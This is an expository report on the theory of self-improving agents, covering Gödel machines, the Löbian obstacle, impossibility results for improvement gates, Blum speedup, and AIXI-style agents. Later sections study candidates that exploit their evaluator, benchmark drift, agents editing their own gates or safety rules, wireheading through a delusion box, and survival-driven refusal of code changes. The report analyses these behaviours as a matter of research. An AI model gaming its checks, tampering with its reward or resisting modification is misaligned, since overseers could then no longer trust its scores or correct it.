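Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine carries out a rewrite, starting it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later. This global optimality theorem applies to every utility function that the axioms can express.

The proof relies on the fact that the machine starts a rewrite only after proving a target theorem. This theorem is an inequality whose right-hand side is the utility of leaving switchbit at 0. In that case p keeps running, so this utility accounts for every rewrite the searcher would find later, when it would find it, and all the consequences. If waiting for a later rewrite were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine would not have proved it.

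The left-hand side likewise covers everything that happens after the switch, including any further rewrites by the new searcher. The machine therefore needs no separate method for judging changes to how it rewrites itself. Schmidhuber describes this as a collapse of all meta-levels into one.

Consistent axioms are not enough for the theorem to hold in the real world. For example, the axiom that pressing a red button earns 100 points creates no contradiction, even if the button is disconnected. A machine with this axiom might prove that it should rewrite itself to press the button forever, which would be optimal under the axioms but useless in reality.

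The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the new program is the best possible one. Suppose a machine earns one point an hour and has 100 hours left. Rewrite A would earn two points an hour but end the search for proofs. If the machine waits, its searcher will find nothing for 95 hours and then find rewrite B, which earns ten points an hour. Waiting gives 95 + 50 = 145 points and A gives 200, so the machine can switch to A, although B is a much better program.

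The result changes if, one hour from now, the searcher would also find a version of A that keeps searching. By waiting for it, the machine would earn 1 + 188 + 50 = 239 points, so the target theorem for A would be false. A rewrite only has to beat what the current searcher would find, which is easier when that searcher is worse. The searcher may also never find a rewrite.

Within these limits, the machine can change almost anything. It may give the proof searcher a larger share of the computing time, add proved theorems to its axioms, or use ten years of a hundred-year lifetime to build faster hardware. If the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, it may delete the proof searcher.

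The machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. A function that assigns huge rewards to doing nothing would fail this test, because those rewards have no value under the current function. A function that leads to the same decisions but takes less time to evaluate could pass. The Gödel machine is therefore the first learner in this report whose design favors keeping its goal while it rewrites the rest of its code.

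### Searching for proofs

The initial searcher applies the restarting version of Levin search to proof techniques. It gives each technique w a probability P(w) = K^(−l), where l is the number of instructions in w and K is the number of possible instructions. Like OOPS, it undoes a technique's changes to temporary memory after each test. Schmidhuber calls this bias-optimal proof search.

Let k measure the difficulty of a task, and suppose that some technique w always produces the necessary proof within f(k) steps. As in any Levin search, the total time is then at most a constant multiple of f(k)/P(w). Schmidhuber writes the bound as

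O(f(k)/P(w)) = O(f(k)),

because P(w) doesn't depend on k.

Searching through proof techniques instead of proofs helps when a proof is long but regular. A loop of a few instructions can write out a million-line proof, which a search through all proofs in order of length would never reach in practice.

The factor 1/P(w) can still make the search impractically long. With 50 possible instructions, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of about 10^(−17). If it runs for 1,000 steps, f(k)/P(w) is about 10^20 steps, or some 3,100 years at a billion steps per second. The machine may later improve these odds by changing P, or by reusing successful techniques as OOPS does, but it has to find its first useful rewrite with its initial searcher. Schmidhuber leaves open which theorems a designer should supply as extra axioms to make the search feasible.

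### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Marcus Hutter's "fastest algorithm for all well-defined problems", published in 2002, also searches for proofs, but its searcher never changes. The algorithm receives a formal description of a function, such as prime factorisation, and an input x. It goes through all proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably compute the function on every input within a proved time limit. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best limit found so far for x. If the fastest such program takes t steps on x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

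(1 + ε)t + c

steps. The designer can make ε as small as desired, and c depends on the function but not on x.

For ε = 0.1, a ten-hour computation takes at most eleven hours plus the time c. Levin search multiplies the running time by an enormous factor, whereas Hutter's algorithm adds an enormous constant. Searching all 1,000-bit strings for one proof would already mean checking about 10^301 candidates.

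Schmidhuber claims two main advantages for the Gödel machine. It can install a faster proof searcher once it proves that the change is worthwhile, which reduces the constant overhead. It also needs to prove only what matters for its utility, so to factor one number, it doesn't have to find a program that provably factors every number. These advantages are real, but the machine gains the first only after it finds a proof, and the initial search for that proof has a large constant overhead of its own.

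Schmidhuber gives an example in which a first proof is easy. AIXI(t,l), Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, begins with a set-up phase in which it checks all proofs up to length L. This takes on the order of L · 2^L steps, or about 10^32 for L = 100. Suppose a Gödel machine uses AIXI(t,l) as its initial policy in a world where pressing a lever always pays the maximum reward. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up phase and start pressing, but the designer has then already put most of the solution into the axioms.

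### Improvements without proofs

A Gödel machine ignores every improvement whose value it cannot prove. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent list of axioms that includes arithmetic and can be generated by a program leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include target theorems. For certain environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem, so it keeps its initial policy for its whole lifetime. *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) relates these cases to Rice's theorem and Blum's speed-up theorem. A machine with a limited lifetime also misses improvements whose proofs it can't find in that time.

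Schmidhuber answers that people face the same limits on what they can prove. But people often adopt an improvement because it did well in tests. A Gödel machine may do this too, though it must first prove that relying on such tests has higher expected utility than its current method.

The difficulty of finding long proofs is a weaker objection now than it was in 2003, because AI systems can write very long formal proofs that computers check. However, a prover has to start from axioms. Mathematicians largely agree on the axioms of arithmetic, but nobody has a comparable list for environments such as a kitchen or a stock market.

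*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the environment depend on assumed prior probabilities for the agent's observations, and even on the assumption that its memory is reliable, so they are no more trustworthy than statistical calculations. Schmidhuber replies that axioms can describe uncertainty as well as anything else, and that researchers constantly prove theorems about learning in random environments. This shows that the machine can reason about an uncertain world using probabilities, but the objection is about where those probabilities come from. If the environment axioms contained Leike and Hutter's bad prior, under which any departure from a fixed policy ends all reward, the machine could correctly deduce that it should never explore.

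### The Löbian obstacle

Another problem arises when a rewrite changes the proof searcher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) explains it with a machine M that reasons in a formal system S. M may perform an action once it has established a statement A. To save time, M builds an assistant M′ that also reasons in S and reports when it has proved A.

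M has an exact description of how M′ works, so when M′ reports a proof of A, M can conclude that S proves A. But M needs A itself, and S provides no general way to infer A from "S proves A". M therefore has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed.

Löb's theorem is the reason. If S proves the sentence "if S proves A, then A", then S already proves A. A consistent system can therefore vouch for its own proofs only in cases where it doesn't need to. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency:

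1. Suppose S proves "if S proves A, then A".
2. Add "not A" to S as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that S does not prove A.
3. Adding "not A" to S produces a contradiction exactly when S proves A. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent, so S proves A.

In a Gödel machine, M is the current program and M′ is its successor. Some rewrites avoid the problem. In the faster-searcher example, both searchers find the same proofs, so the machine only has to compare their speeds. But a new searcher may make rewrites that the old one would never have made. Although the current program can prove that its successor will act only on proved target theorems, it cannot conclude in general that those theorems will be true.

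Schmidhuber argues that later changes won't be destructive because the machine makes a change only if it can prove the change useful, taking into account its effects on all later changes. This is correct. The optimality theorem covers every rewrite that the machine proves useful, and Löb's theorem doesn't contradict it. But the machine may be unable to prove the usefulness of many good changes to its searcher, and so would never make them.

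### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to let each program use a stronger system than its successor. Let S₁ be S together with axioms stating that whatever S proves is true, let S₂ add the same for S₁, and so on. A program that uses S₁₀ can trust a successor that uses S₉, which can trust one that uses S₈. After ten rewrites, the machine is back at S and can't trust another successor that uses S. Each rewrite also reduces what the machine can prove.

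The designer could instead allow M to act on "S proves A" wherever it may act on A. This rule handles the assistant's report, but Weaver describes two situations that it doesn't cover. In one, M proves "A, or S proves A" without proving either half. M is still not allowed to act, even though either half alone would permit the action.

In the other situation, M needs a statement A(n) to hold for every number n, but it can prove only that S proves each A(n) separately. No consistent system can always infer from this that A(n) holds for all n. Let A(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If n encodes no such proof, S can confirm this by a finite check. If it does, S is inconsistent and proves everything. Either way S proves A(n), and S can carry out this reasoning itself. If S could then conclude that A(n) holds for all n, it would have proved its own consistency.

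Weaver's solution adds a symbol □ to the language, where □A means that A is assertible, i.e. has a perfect justification. The axioms allow the step from A to □A but not the reverse. Weaver proves that the enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. In both difficult situations, M can now prove that the statement it needs is assertible. If the axioms of S are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible.

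M obtains only □A, not A, so its designer has to decide that □A is good enough to act on. M also cannot use the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for statements that contain □. The guarantee still depends on the truth of S, which M cannot prove.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) removes one of the conditions that Löb's theorem requires, so the theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. The paper models agents whose knowledge is true and whose beliefs are consistent, but who don't always know whether they know something. This suits agents with incomplete information, such as people, but it gives up some of the exact self-knowledge that the Gödel machine's proofs rely on.

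Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also proposed a method called parametric polymorphism, which uses an unspecified number κ in place of a fixed level in the chain of systems. According to the LessWrong discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an agent of this kind can always build a successor like itself, and can prove this. The discussion distinguishes satisficers, which accept any good enough action, from "meliorizers", which improve on a fallback policy. It describes true maximisers as untenable. A Gödel machine resembles a meliorizer, because it compares each rewrite with leaving its program alone. Solutions that work only for satisficers would therefore remove this central comparison.

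### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on implementing the Gödel machine. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he divides the machine into a Solver, a Searcher that looks for proofs, and a Scheduler that splits time between them. The Searcher can read and change all three.

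Steunebrink first built a programming system called Sleight, in which running code can inspect and alter its own source, its variables and the list of procedures it is currently carrying out. Sleight divides computation into very small blocks, and a program can pause between any two of them to examine itself. An ordinary desktop computer gives it about 50 million opportunities per second to do so. A program can easily break itself, but it can't crash the interpreter that runs it.

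Earlier designs for self-inspecting languages were based on an imagined endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. A program could change the rules it ran under by altering the interpreter above it. Steunebrink objected that an infinite tower leaves the whole system's meaning without a foundation. Sleight uses one interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. It takes a state off the stack to move up a level and puts one on to move down.

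Steunebrink considered the problem of how a program can inspect itself at any time to be solved, but in 2013 the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding Sleight's rules of operation in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about, and he mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Automated provers are usually designed to reason about facts that do not change, but a Gödel machine's prover is part of the changing system it has to describe. Steunebrink was also not too optimistic about starting such a machine and waiting for it to improve itself. He thought people would probably have to test and correct it as it grew, much as they raise children.

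### The recursion theorem and the Gödel machine

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues connected the Gödel machine to their program, which simulates its own code for a limited time, scores the result and outputs an edited version. They replaced its scoring rule with one that accepts a rewrite only if the simulated run contains a valid proof of a target theorem whose time t₁ has not yet passed. They also replaced its editor with Schmidhuber's bias-optimal proof search.

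Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is equivalent to a Gödel machine with the same axioms and utility function. Both start with the same code, make the same rewrites in the same order, and respond identically to their environment between rewrites. The global optimality theorem therefore applies to both. The equivalence is not very surprising, since the new parts come from the Gödel machine, and it does not make proofs easier to find. It does show that self-reference requires the recursion theorem only once, to produce the first program. Later versions keep access to their own text as long as they remain in the same standard form.

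They also proved that in the general construction, with no restriction on the scoring rule, such a program can reach any program text through a finite series of rewrites in which every intermediate version still works. It can even replace the core that carries out the rewriting by storing a new core as data, redirecting control to it, and then overwriting the old one.

Rewriting can therefore change any safety rule written into the program's text. Only a barrier outside the program, such as hardware it can't alter, could protect the rule unconditionally. However, the theorem's proof uses a scoring rule that accepts every change. A Gödel machine accepts a change only with a proof, so it may never make most of the rewrites the theorem shows are possible.

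### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, keeps the idea of an agent that edits its own code but replaces the proof with benchmark tests. It uses large language models to write new versions of a coding agent, measures how well they solve programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions from which later ones can descend. It can therefore use improvements that nobody knows how to prove, but a good test score doesn't guarantee that a change is worth making. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, found that an agent's benchmark score can be a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement, because a low-scoring agent can have better descendants than a high-scoring one. They therefore judge an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This statistically estimates a rewrite's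 effect on all the rewrites that follow it, which the target theorem would cover by proof.

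## Can a program judge its own improvements?

A Gödel machine misses good rewrites that it can't prove useful, and benchmark tests can let bad ones through. An ideal test would accept every improvement, reject every other rewrite, and always reach a decision. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no program can do all three.

### A candidate that reverses the verdict

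In this model, an agent is a program p with a score J(p), which measures how good the agent really is. The score may be incomputable, since it can depend on everything the agent would ever do. A candidate q is an improvement on p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a program V that receives p and q, always halts, and returns 1 to accept the rewrite or 0 to reject it. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

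The proof that no gate has both properties uses a very simple score: J(p) is 1 if p halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it is 0. Let p be a program that always outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. For any gate V, the recursion theorem lets us write a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. It computes V(p, q), using its own text as q.
2. If the result is 1, it outputs 0.
3. If the result is 0, it outputs 1.

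Because V always halts, it either accepts or rejects q. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement on p, so V is not complete.

For example, suppose a gate runs each candidate for a million steps and accepts it if it has output 1 by then. The candidate q begins by running this gate on itself, which takes at least a million steps. The gate's time limit therefore expires before q has output anything, and the gate rejects q. But once q has computed this result, it outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

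The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others. The candidate behaves like the worse program if the gate accepts it and like the better one if the gate rejects it. The score could be an agent's expected reward in a random environment or its success rate on a set of tasks.

This is very close to a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, which says that no general procedure can decide any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is such a property. Moser and colleagues say that their result on gates nearly restates Rice's theorem and that their proof techniques are classical. They see their contribution as constructing the explicit candidate, which formalizes a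 program that exploits its evaluator, extending the argument to searches, and working out which restrictions restore the guarantees.

### Searching, chance and secrecy

To improve itself, a program only has to find one improvement among the proposals it receives, so it need not judge every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues consider a searcher that receives p and the full code of a proposal generator, and returns either one of the proposals or "none found". The searcher must never return a proposal that is not an improvement, and must return one of the proposals whenever the generator offers an improvement.

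No searcher that always halts can do this for every generator. The proof uses a generator that proposes one candidate, q, followed by endless copies of p. The program q runs the searcher on this generator and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program no better than p. If it doesn't, q is the only improvement the generator proposes, and the searcher has missed it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it is about deciding whether a program has a property, not about finding a program that has it.

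Random choices don't help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always halts, and decides correctly with a probability of at least 2/3 for every pair of programs. If it needs ten tosses for some pair, an ordinary program can run it on all 1,024 possible results and return the more common decision. The number of possible results is finite for every pair because the gate always halts, so the ordinary program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible.

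Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an attacker to build the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate with memory has a bad candidate for each state its memory can reach.

Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program. As with the outside proposals in Putnam's argument, consulting a person helps only if no program could produce the same decisions.

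A gate that accepts only proved improvements, as in a Gödel machine, is sound if its axioms are true. But for the simple score above, it must miss infinitely many improvements. Suppose p runs forever and q outputs 1. Then q is an improvement, but proving this requires proving that p never outputs 1. If the system could prove every true statement of this kind, we could solve the halting problem by running each program while searching for a proof that it never stops. A system that misses only finitely many improvements is also impossible, because adding the missing ones as axioms would give a system that misses none.

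### Time limits and drift

Time limits restore both guarantees in a weaker form. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A searcher can give the generator a limited time to produce each of the first B proposals, test each for T steps, and return the first that scores higher than p. With B = 1,000, a million steps to produce each proposal and another million to test it, this takes about two billion steps. The candidate that reverses the verdict is now harmless, since it would have to run the whole search within its own million steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

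The limits can vary, as long as the searcher can compute them beforehand. The method also extends to agents that act in an environment, if the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite and all probabilities and rewards are rational numbers. If the probabilities and rewards can be any computable real numbers, no program can always determine whether one score is higher than another. Even then, a gate can accept rewrites whose gain exceeds a chosen margin.

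These guarantees concern only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls. For example, suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit of one minute per task. The original program solves all ten, but takes two minutes for each. Every rewrite makes one more task fast and one more task fail:

| Rewrites so far | Solved within a minute | Solved in two minutes | Failed | Benchmark score | True score |
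|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the benchmark accepts all five rewrites, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks as before. This can happen even if no candidate contains information about the gate. Whether this counts as a loss depends on the users. If they can't wait longer than a minute, the original program was useless to them and the benchmark was right. If they can wait, an occasional test with a three-minute limit would reveal the damage. Moser and colleagues recommend such tests, but leave open how fast the true score can fall when the proposer adapts to the test schedule.

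### Rewrites chosen with limited data

A gate may also have too little data. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that can change the class of prediction rules it chooses from. In the paper's example, the learner uses the sign of a polynomial to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, and it can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this seems useful. The sign of a degree-9 polynomial can match any labels on ten different points, so the learner can fit ten randomly labelled points perfectly and still be unable to predict the next label.

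The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. By a classical theorem, if the VC dimension is finite, a learner with enough data will probably come as close as desired to the best rule in the class, and the amount of data needed doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. No such guarantee is possible if the VC dimension is infinite.

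For a self-modifying learner, the relevant class contains every rule it could reach through any series of rewrites. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if and only if this class has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A version with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but a learner that can reach every possible rule through such versions has no guarantee. Changing only the training method doesn't enlarge the class, but it can't provide the guarantee if the class is already too large.

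Wang and colleagues propose a gate with two conditions:

- The error on a separate validation set must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between validation error and true error, and τ is a margin chosen beforehand.
- All rules of the new version must belong to a fixed class with a VC dimension of at most K.

With high probability, every rewrite that passes this gate reduces the true error by at least τ. If the learner starts with an error of 30%, the best rule in the fixed class has an error of 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 rewrites.

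The gate can be very strict. Up to a constant factor, ε is the square root of (K + ln(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If the factor is 1, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples give an ε of about 0.048, and a rewrite must reduce the validation error by almost 11 percentage points. With a million examples, two points are enough. The learner may reuse the validation set for many rewrites only if its designer fixed the class and the thresholds before seeing that set.

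The guarantee also requires that the learner can't weaken the gate. If the learner can edit the gate, something must also check that each edit preserves the limit on the VC dimension. Wang and colleagues admit that they don't fully solve this regress. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or applying the same requirement to every change to it.

### Proving that a program is the shortest

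A self-rewriting program may also need to determine when to stop. Suppose it rewrites itself to become as short as possible without changing its output. It can often prove that a particular rewrite is shorter and has the same output, but proving that no shorter version exists is much harder.

Chaitin, in *Elegant Lisp Programs*, a lecture from 1996, calls a program elegant if no shorter program has the same output. He used a version of the language Lisp, in which a program is an expression with a value. Let S be a formal system that proves only true statements about which expressions are elegant, and write S itself as a Lisp expression of N characters. Chaitin put S inside a larger expression W, which has exactly 410 more characters and works as follows:

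1. W measures S and adds 410, which gives W's own length.
2. It goes through the proofs of S until it finds one that some expression longer than W is elegant.
3. It evaluates that expression and returns the result.

If the second step succeeded, W would have the same value as an elegant expression longer than W, which contradicts the definition of elegance. Hence S can't prove that any expression of more than N + 410 characters is elegant. For example, a 5,000-character system can't certify any expression longer than 5,410 characters. Every possible value has a shortest expression, so there are infinitely many elegant expressions, but S can certify only finitely many.

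Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, had already measured the difficulty of proving theorems by the number of bits in the axioms. Adding axioms to S raises the limit but also makes S longer. A program that takes no input and invents its own axioms gains almost nothing, provided the axioms are true. Its original text generates all its later proofs, so the length of that text, plus a constant, determines the limit.

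A rewriter can still reach the shortest program without being able to prove that it is the shortest. Schubert showed this in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem* (1974) for programs that must reproduce a finite list of inputs and outputs. No procedure that always halts can find the shortest such program for every list. But a rewriter can approach it as one approximates K(x) from above. At stage n, it chooses the shortest program it has found that gives each listed output within n steps. If ties always go to the same program, the choice changes only finitely often, so the shortest program is limit-computable.

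For an infinite list, such as all the values of a function, one limit isn't always enough. Schubert imagines a growing community of thinkers who all see the list. Thinker i looks for the shortest program that answers the first i inputs correctly and has not yet given a wrong answer to any other input. The program this thinker settles on never gives a wrong answer, but it may run forever on some later input.

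Any program shorter than the shortest correct one gives a wrong answer or no answer on some input. Every thinker eventually drops a program that gives a wrong answer. If a program gives no answer to input 50, for example, every thinker from number 50 on rejects it. Since there are only finitely many shorter programs, all but finitely many thinkers settle on a correct program of minimal length. But there is no general method for telling which thinkers have succeeded.

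### Functions with no fastest program

A program that rewrites itself to run faster may have no final version. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable functions have no fastest program. For any computable standard of a large speedup, such as taking only the square root of the time, there is a function for which every program that computes it can be replaced by another that is faster by that standard on all but finitely many inputs.

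Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, gives a construction for the square root. It numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines a problem with one answer, 0 or 1, for each input length n. To choose the answer, it runs programs 1 through n, stopping program i after 2^(2^(n−i)) steps. Among the programs that finish in time, it takes the first one that earlier answers have not already contradicted, and makes the correct answer the opposite of that program's output. If there is no such program, the answer is 0. A program that keeps finishing within its limit will eventually get a wrong answer, so any program i that solves the problem needs more than 2^(2^(n−i)) steps for all large n.

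Most of the running time goes into the first few programs, which have the highest limits. But each program matters at most once, at the length where the construction contradicts it. A faster solution stores a table of the lengths at which this happens for the first k programs and never runs them again. Each further entry reduces the running time to roughly its square root, so a longer table can always improve the program. For n = 6, ignoring constant factors, 2^64 steps would take 585 years at a billion steps per second. One more entry reduces this to 2^32 steps, which take about four seconds, and another reduces it to 65,536 steps.

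The table is hard to fill in because some of the first k programs are never contradicted, and no general procedure can tell which. *Ten Years of Speedup* (Van Emde Boas, 1975) describes a version that stores only how many of the k programs the construction will ever contradict. When k is 10, the number is between 0 and 10, so one of eleven known programs is both correct and fast. A program whose number is too low stops checking too early and may give as many as ten wrong answers, while one whose number is too high never stops running the slow checks.

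Blum first gave a faulty argument that no computable method can find the faster programs for a function whose every program has a much faster rival. He had shown that no computable list of programs for such a function contains a much faster rival for every program. However, applying a speedup method repeatedly would only produce a list in which each program is faster than the one before, and some program outside the list might still be faster than all of them. In a later paper, he proved that when the speedups are large enough, no computable method turns every program for the function into a much faster one.

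The faster programs may also be extremely long. Helm and Young, in *On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups*, proved that for some functions the faster program's size has no computable bound in terms of the old program's size. By contrast, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2001) presents a short proof-searching algorithm that matches the fastest provable program up to a constant factor on large inputs. The algorithm avoids Blum's theorem by ignoring programs without a proof of correctness. For Sheffield's problem, it never uses a faster program whose table it can't verify.

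### Do these results apply to ordinary programs?

A programmer may object that nobody wants to solve a problem designed to contradict every fast program, or to install a rewrite that runs its own gate and does the opposite. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems concern the worst case. The theorems don't rule out self-improvement, or useful gates for a restricted set of rewrites. Van Emde Boas points out that a faster program is worthless if it is faster only on inputs larger than 10^1000.

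Many functions have a best program up to a constant factor. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971) note that not every computable function allows Blum's kind of speedup. The usual methods for sorting by comparisons are optimal up to a constant factor. Sheffield shows that matrix multiplication also has an optimal method if the program may use random numbers. To check whether C is the product of A and B, one multiplies a random vector by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the vector. For matrices with a thousand rows, this takes about three million multiplications instead of the billion that the standard method needs for the product. Twenty such checks miss a wrong product with a probability of less than one in a million. Levin search can therefore test every program's answers with little computation and without a proof that the program is correct.

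Weaker forms of endless improvement do occur in natural problems. Van Emde Boas gives the example of deciding whether some string fails to match a given regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings. The patterns here may also use an operator that repeats a part twice. Every program that solves this problem needs memory exponential in the pattern's length on infinitely many patterns, although another program handles those same patterns with very little. A programmer can always add another special case, which on some patterns saves an enormous amount of memory.

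The objection is also weaker against gates that judge many rewrites in succession. A proposer that learns from a gate's decisions can come to exploit the gate without being designed to. The drift in the benchmark example doesn't require a strange program either, since speeding up some tasks while slowing others is an ordinary side effect of optimisation. The statistical result does depend on the worst case in one respect, because it requires a guarantee for every possible distribution of data. A learner without such a guarantee may still predict well on the data it encounters, but if the gate has already used all of that data to choose rewrites, checking this requires new data.

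## Universal agents that can replace their own policy or goal

The gates and proof searchers described so far evaluate rewrites by a score fixed in advance. An agent that can rewrite all of its code could also replace the score. For example, a chess program might change its definition of winning because that is easier than winning. Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on how it evaluates its own future. Researchers have mostly studied this question with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power, so that the agents' choices depend only on their goals and beliefs.

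### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000 and joins Solomonoff induction to the maximisation of expected reward. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI treats every program q for the reference machine as a possible environment, which reads the agent's actions and prints observations. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far. Its prior probability is

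ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over all programs q that answer the actions in h with the observations in h.

This works like the universal prior, except that the data now depend on the agent's actions. Let ξ(o | h, a) be the resulting probability of observing o after history h and action a, and r(o) the reward in o. The value of an action is then

Q(h, a) = Σ ξ(o | h, a) · [r(o) + V(hao)], summed over all observations o,

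where V(h) is the largest Q(h, a) over all actions a, and V is 0 at the end of the agent's life. AIXI always takes an action with the largest Q.

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In both programs, a left lever gives a reward of 0.5 every time. A right lever gives nothing in the shorter program and 1 in the longer one. With one pull remaining, AIXI chooses the left lever, because its reward of 0.5 is more than the right lever's expected reward of 0.2. With ten pulls remaining, AIXI explores by trying the right lever first. This reveals which program is true and gives an expected total of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6, compared with 5 from the left lever alone.

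This definition doesn't allow for self-modification. V(h) assumes that AIXI will choose the best action at every later step by the same rule. An environment program can end all reward, but it can't change the rule that picks the next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI's possible environments also can't include an exact copy of AIXI, because each environment is a program and no program computes AIXI.

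### The offer to become simple

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied agents that closely resemble AIXI but can modify their own code. The environment can read this code but can't change it. They compared four agents with different utility functions:

- The reinforcement-learning agent adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and every step of delay halves the value.
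- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants its history to have the lowest possible prior probability at some future time, so it looks for observations that rule out many environments.

Orseau and Ring tested these agents with an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit, in which an agent can get an extremely high reward by turning itself into a program that can only repeat some default action. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, an agent that maximises utility accepts because no other action gives it as much utility.

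Whether an offer is good enough depends on the agent's utility function. A reinforcement-learning agent that earns 0.6 per step should accept a guaranteed 1. A goal-seeking agent should accept if the environment will then bring about the goal sooner than the agent could. A knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to accept if the environment will then provide more surprising observations than the agent could find by itself. It is less clear whether a prediction-seeking agent should accept, because the simple program may not make the predictions that the agent's utility function counts. The survival agent in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* has to refuse, because it gets utility only while its original code is intact.

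If the offer is genuine, accepting it is right by the agent's own utility function. But an agent that accepts after misjudging the offer can't correct the mistake, because the program that could have corrected it no longer exists.

An agent can also get more reward without changing its code. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to show it anything. Let p be the probability that the box exists, and r the average reward the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent uses the box, it expects at least p, because the box can always show a reward of 1. Otherwise it expects at most pr + (1 − p). The reinforcement-learning agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds for r = 0.5. Ring and Orseau argue that the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would use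 it too. The knowledge-seeking agent would avoid constant use, since it can't learn anything from observations it has written itself.

If the environment can also overwrite the agent's code, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box may behave exactly like a survival agent. Ring and Orseau show this for a simple case where the only alternative to the original code is a program that sets the box to show no reward. The agent already has the maximum reward and can lose it only if its code is overwritten.

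### Utility computed from a model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed a remedy for the delusion box. The agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model's state instead of directly from its observations.

In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next position. It can watch the switch or overwrite its own observations. If it watches, it is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5. An agent that compared its predictions with its observations could average 1 by overwriting the observations, but Hibbard's agent compares its predictions with the switch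 in its model, so it keeps watching.

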